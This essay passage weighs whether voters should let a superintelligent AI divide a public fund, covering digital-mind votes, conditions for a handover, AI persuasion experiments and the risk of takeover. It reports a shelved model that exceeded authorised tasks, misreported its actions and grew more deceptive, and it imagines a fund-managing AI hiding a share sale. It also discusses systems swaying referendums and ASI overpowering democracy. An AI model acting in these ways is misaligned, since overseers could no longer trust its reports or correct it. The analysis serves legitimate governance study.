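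Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to an amateur's veto over the moves of chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the amateur and Carlsen both want to win, whereas people who disagree about a fund may want different things. Hall points out that many political problems come from conflicts of values that intelligence cannot resolve. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI may well discover which values are correct, if any are. If none are, he would have it act as a parliament of the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would come to favour maximising total wellbeing, for example, that theory would get half the seats.

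It is hard to see why voters who ignored the machine's advice would then put it in charge. He replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more able successor despite some disagreements. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) may offer a better answer. As long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence, almost everyone has a reason to agree to share the gains, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn. Americans in 2026 have less reason than most, since many of the leading companies are American.

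His argument depends heavily on the size of the stakes. He guesses that a future left to human habits would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between moral theories, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. Suppose, then, that keeping human control is worth 1 and a successful handover is worth 100. If a failed handover is worth nothing, attempting one has the higher expected value as long as the chance of success is above 1 per cent. If a failed handover is worth minus 100, the chance has to be above 50.5 per cent. Huge stakes therefore make it worse to choose the wrong machine, as well as worse never to choose one. They also favour testing, because a delay of a few decades is small compared with a future lasting billions of years. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that people should wait for strong evidence, though he worries that action to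 prevent a handover in the short term could prevent it permanently.

### Votes for digital minds

He first replies to the charge that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that not having one could disenfranchise far more. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital. If they are conscious and people deny them political rights, the excluded would vastly outnumber today's electorate. Giving them the vote would fit liberal principles, and they would eventually make nearly all the decisions because there would be so many of them. On this account, a handover could happen by extending democracy.

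People disagree about whether any digital system will be conscious. Even if some are, Bostrom and colleagues see a problem with giving each of them a vote, because software is easy to copy. Suppose it costs $10 to create a digital citizen and run it through an election. A company could then match the votes of all 260 million American adults for $2.6 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of what the fund pays out in a year. The $10 figure is invented, but a low price is plausible. A society in this position must deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let the rich buy elections by creating voters.

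Bostrom and colleagues mention a possible solution, in which a mind that copies itself has to split its vote with the copy, so that nobody can gain influence by multiplying. But this rule would also prevent digital minds from outvoting people through sheer numbers, which is how Bentham's Bulldog expects their votes to produce a handover. Each copy could end up with a billionth of a vote, rather than the equal standing that he argues for on liberal principles.

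His second reply is a compromise in which people keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they value. This would leave nearly all of the dispute over AI benefits to democracy, because the profits, shares, medicines and computing power that people are now arguing about are all on Earth. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people might go on making serious moral mistakes nearby, which would harm the farmer among others, but he thinks better decisions elsewhere would justify this.

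He also doubts that taking part in democracy has more than instrumental value. Even if it does, he argues, the gains for billions of digital minds would outweigh one person's loss of a vote. That comparison assumes that the machine would treat those minds well, which people would need to find out first.

### Who would say that the time has come

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to systems that met six conditions.

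1. Alignment: there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims.
2. Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths and are good at it, perhaps better than the best human philosophers.
3. No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values.
4. Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly superior to people before they receive most of them.
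6. Testing: they have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company, and then as advisers on major ones.

The third condition makes the sixth harder to rely on. A good record shows how a system behaved with the values it had at the time, but this system is supposed to change its values. The fourth condition allows only changes made for good reasons, but someone has to judge those reasons, and people may not be able to follow them.

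A leading developer recently found problems with the first condition in its own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at completing complex tasks, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. A system managing a fund would show similar faults if it was asked to divide one year's income, sold some of the shares to raise more, and left the sale out of its report.

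This is one model, and OpenAI intends to find out what went wrong and keep refining it. But this case is good evidence that a system can become more capable without becoming more obedient, so a developer can't infer the first condition from the fifth.

The episode also gives some support to letting developers decide when a system is ready, since OpenAI knew the model better than any outsider did and gave up a launch because of what it found. But OpenAI was judging whether the model followed instructions, which staff can check against a record of its actions, and they have no such record for checking whether a division of AI's benefits is fair. A developer would also have a financial interest in the decision. It could declare a system superhuman because the system favoured low contributions from AI companies, or keep finding faults in one that would give away more of the company's money than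 Congress would.

The system itself may know most about its own abilities, but its claim to be ready is weak evidence. An honest system and a deceptive one that wanted power would both make that claim, so it gives people no reason to think the system is honest. The claim is even weaker evidence when it comes from a model that misreports its actions. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, also interviewed its author for a podcast, where they discussed training several AIs with different rules for weighing evidence to see whether they reach the same moral conclusions. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that having AI systems evaluate their own progress would work well enough.

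Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before adopting it. This would prevent any one company's bias from deciding the matter, but it would not reveal a bias the companies share, and all three would benefit from paying less into the fund. The models may also be slow to agree. When Hall asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing.

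That leaves the public to decide, since the power is theirs to give away. Most voters could not assess the evidence themselves, but they could rely on independent testers, as airline passengers do. A legislature could write the tests before any system was a candidate, so that nobody could adjust them to suit a favourite. It could also give the testers full access to the system. Voters would then decide whether passing the tests was enough. The larger difficulty is that the system might be very good at persuading people to vote for it.

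### A vote that a machine can sway

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the proposal than people who chatted about something non-political. Those who talked to an AI moved 4.6 points further still. The debaters had chosen the proposals and done about eight hours of paid research on them. After the debaters had two further training sessions with the AI that had outperformed them, it still moved participants 4.1 points further than they did.

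Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. If a proposal to hand over the decision started with 45 per cent support, and the system persuaded 48 per cent of the opponents it talked to, it would need to talk to only about 19 per cent of opponents to win a majority. If the law required 60 per cent support, it would need to talk to about 57 per cent of them.

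A real referendum would probably be harder to win. Opponents would campaign too, possibly with their own AI, and some people who had been persuaded would change their minds again before polling day, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation. The debaters had also picked proposals they expected to argue well, and giving up power to a machine may be harder to argue for. Still, AI affected what people did as well as what they said they believed. In another of the experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

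The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the trained debaters. Election law could impose a similar limit, but even a system limited this way could hold millions of conversations at once, each as persuasive as one with a champion debater.

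Persuasion may improve a voter's decision if it teaches her something true, but a system seeking power could choose only the truths that helped it. Bostrom and colleagues consider a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and conclude that consent would then no longer be enough to make a deal acceptable. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. For a vote on a handover, that would mean trusting one AI in order to decide whether to trust another. It would be simpler to ban the candidate system and its developer from the campaign, and to require a second vote a year or two later, so that the effects of any one conversation had time to fade.

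### Whether a people may give up its vote

Even a fair and well-informed vote might not be enough to justify handing the decision to a superhuman system. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Society normally leaves people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his freedom, so respect for it is no longer a reason to uphold the sale.

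A national vote to give up power permanently is in one way worse than a slave contract, because it binds people who voted no and children who had no vote, while a man who sells himself into slavery binds only himself. But letting a machine divide one fund is much milder than slavery, because people still choose their government, their work and where they live. Nobody thinks a person becomes a slave by putting her savings into a trust she can't cancel. Mill's argument against slave contracts therefore has little force against a single fund that nobody depends on. It becomes stronger as the machine takes over more decisions, and is strongest if the machine also controls the income people live on and the means of changing the arrangement.

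The restoration of the French empire is another reason for caution. In November 1852, voters approved it by about 7.8 million to 250,000, a year after Louis-Napoleon had seized power in a coup and silenced much of the opposition. The huge majority was therefore poor evidence of free consent. After the vote, the French had no reliable way to remove him, and his empire ended in 1870 because it was losing a war with Prussia.

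### What citizens can still bargain with

A right to take power back protects people only as far as they can enforce it. Governments have usually needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or wider elites, and so keep more of the country's output for itself.

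Suppose a country's income is 100 and its workers produce 60 of it. A general strike could cost up to 60, so the government has reason to concede a great deal. If machines then raise income to 1,000 and workers produce only 10 of it, a strike could cost at most 10, or 1 per cent of income. The country is ten times richer, but its workers can extract less from the government than before, even in absolute terms.

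People in that position have few powers left besides the vote, which is a strong reason not to give it away. But automation weakens the vote too. A government that ignores an election today risks soldiers refusing its orders and officials stopping work. If machines do those jobs, the result counts only if the government is willing to obey it. A citizen might then be safer letting a system that nobody could bribe or threaten divide the fund than leaving it to an elected government that no longer needed her.

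*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) argues that democracy depends on a balance of power, which artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Suppose a US defence agency builds the first such system and the head of the programme decides to seize power. Congress can order him to give up the system, but he can refuse, and if the president sends the army, the system can defeat it. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it to.

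The essay describes two possible escapes. Progress could be slow and control of AI widely spread, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous generation. Or the system itself could protect democracy and refuse any order to violate people's liberties. A commenter replied that the United States remained a democracy after it built the atomic bomb, and that Oppenheimer didn't take over. Another pointed out that there may be many superintelligent systems rather than one. The first reply is weaker than the second, because a bomb can't collect taxes or police a street, so whoever held it still needed other people.

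If the essay is right, a vote would have force only if the machine or its controllers respected it, so a vote and a machine may not be entirely separate options. That could be an argument for building a machine that protects elections, but it doesn't justify letting the machine decide who gets the money.

Whichever system eventually decides, citizens have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need them, so they have reason to settle some terms early. Bostrom and colleagues propose several aims that could serve as those terms. Everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence should receive some of the benefits, including people who have never heard of AI. Power and wealth should not become needlessly concentrated. The world should also spend at least a tiny part of its new wealth on a wide range of goals, such as a guaranteed income for everyone, that face little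 objection apart from their cost, including some with little support. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level. Even people with almost no bargaining power could then live well if those in power cared about them slightly, but a guarantee made beforehand would be safer than relying on that.

### Temporary, partial and permanent handovers

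Congress could let a system divide the fund for five years, after which the power would return to Congress unless it voted to renew. This is safer than a permanent handover that Congress could repeal, because a system that wanted to stay in charge would have to win a renewal vote rather than only prevent a repeal. Officials would also need to keep dividing part of the fund themselves, or after a decade nobody would know how to take over. A developer that followed the system's decisions under such a law would still be deferring to democracy, since elected representatives had delegated the power and could take it back.

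Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible too, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But he denies that human control is obviously the safer starting point, because people have also kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. That is a good reason not to assume that voters will correct their mistakes. Still, voters who wrongly keep the power can hand it over later, as long as they haven't done something permanent with it in the meantime, while voters who wrongly give it up can recover it only if the system allows it.

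In a partial handover, voters could guarantee everyone a minimum payment and let the system distribute the rest. Or they could decide how much weight to give need relative to contribution, and let the system calculate the payments. Both arrangements use the system's skill at prediction and leave the ranking of claims to people. But a partial handover could grow. If the system did well with a tenth of the fund, Congress might give it a fifth, then a half, without anyone voting on whether it should control the whole fund. A cap that only a referendum could raise would prevent that.

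A permanent handover would protect people from later voters, since a majority that became less generous could not cancel the farmer's payments. Forethought's podcast discussed whether humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Ulysses's crew untied him once the ship was safely past, whereas a permanent handover could not be undone. According to the essay on the end of democracy, a machine built to protect democracy whatever anyone ordered would also resist people trying to repair a mistake in its design, and would rule out any better form of government that people might later discover.

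A permanent gift is easier to defend than a permanent grant of power over the givers. American voters could put a twentieth of the fund into a trust for people abroad and give up any right to take it back. The voters would be no less free afterwards, so Mill's objection would not apply, and the recipients would not depend on the next American election. But if a superhuman system ran the trust, the farmer would live under a decision-maker she had never chosen. To address this, the trust could give only its recipients the power to replace the system.
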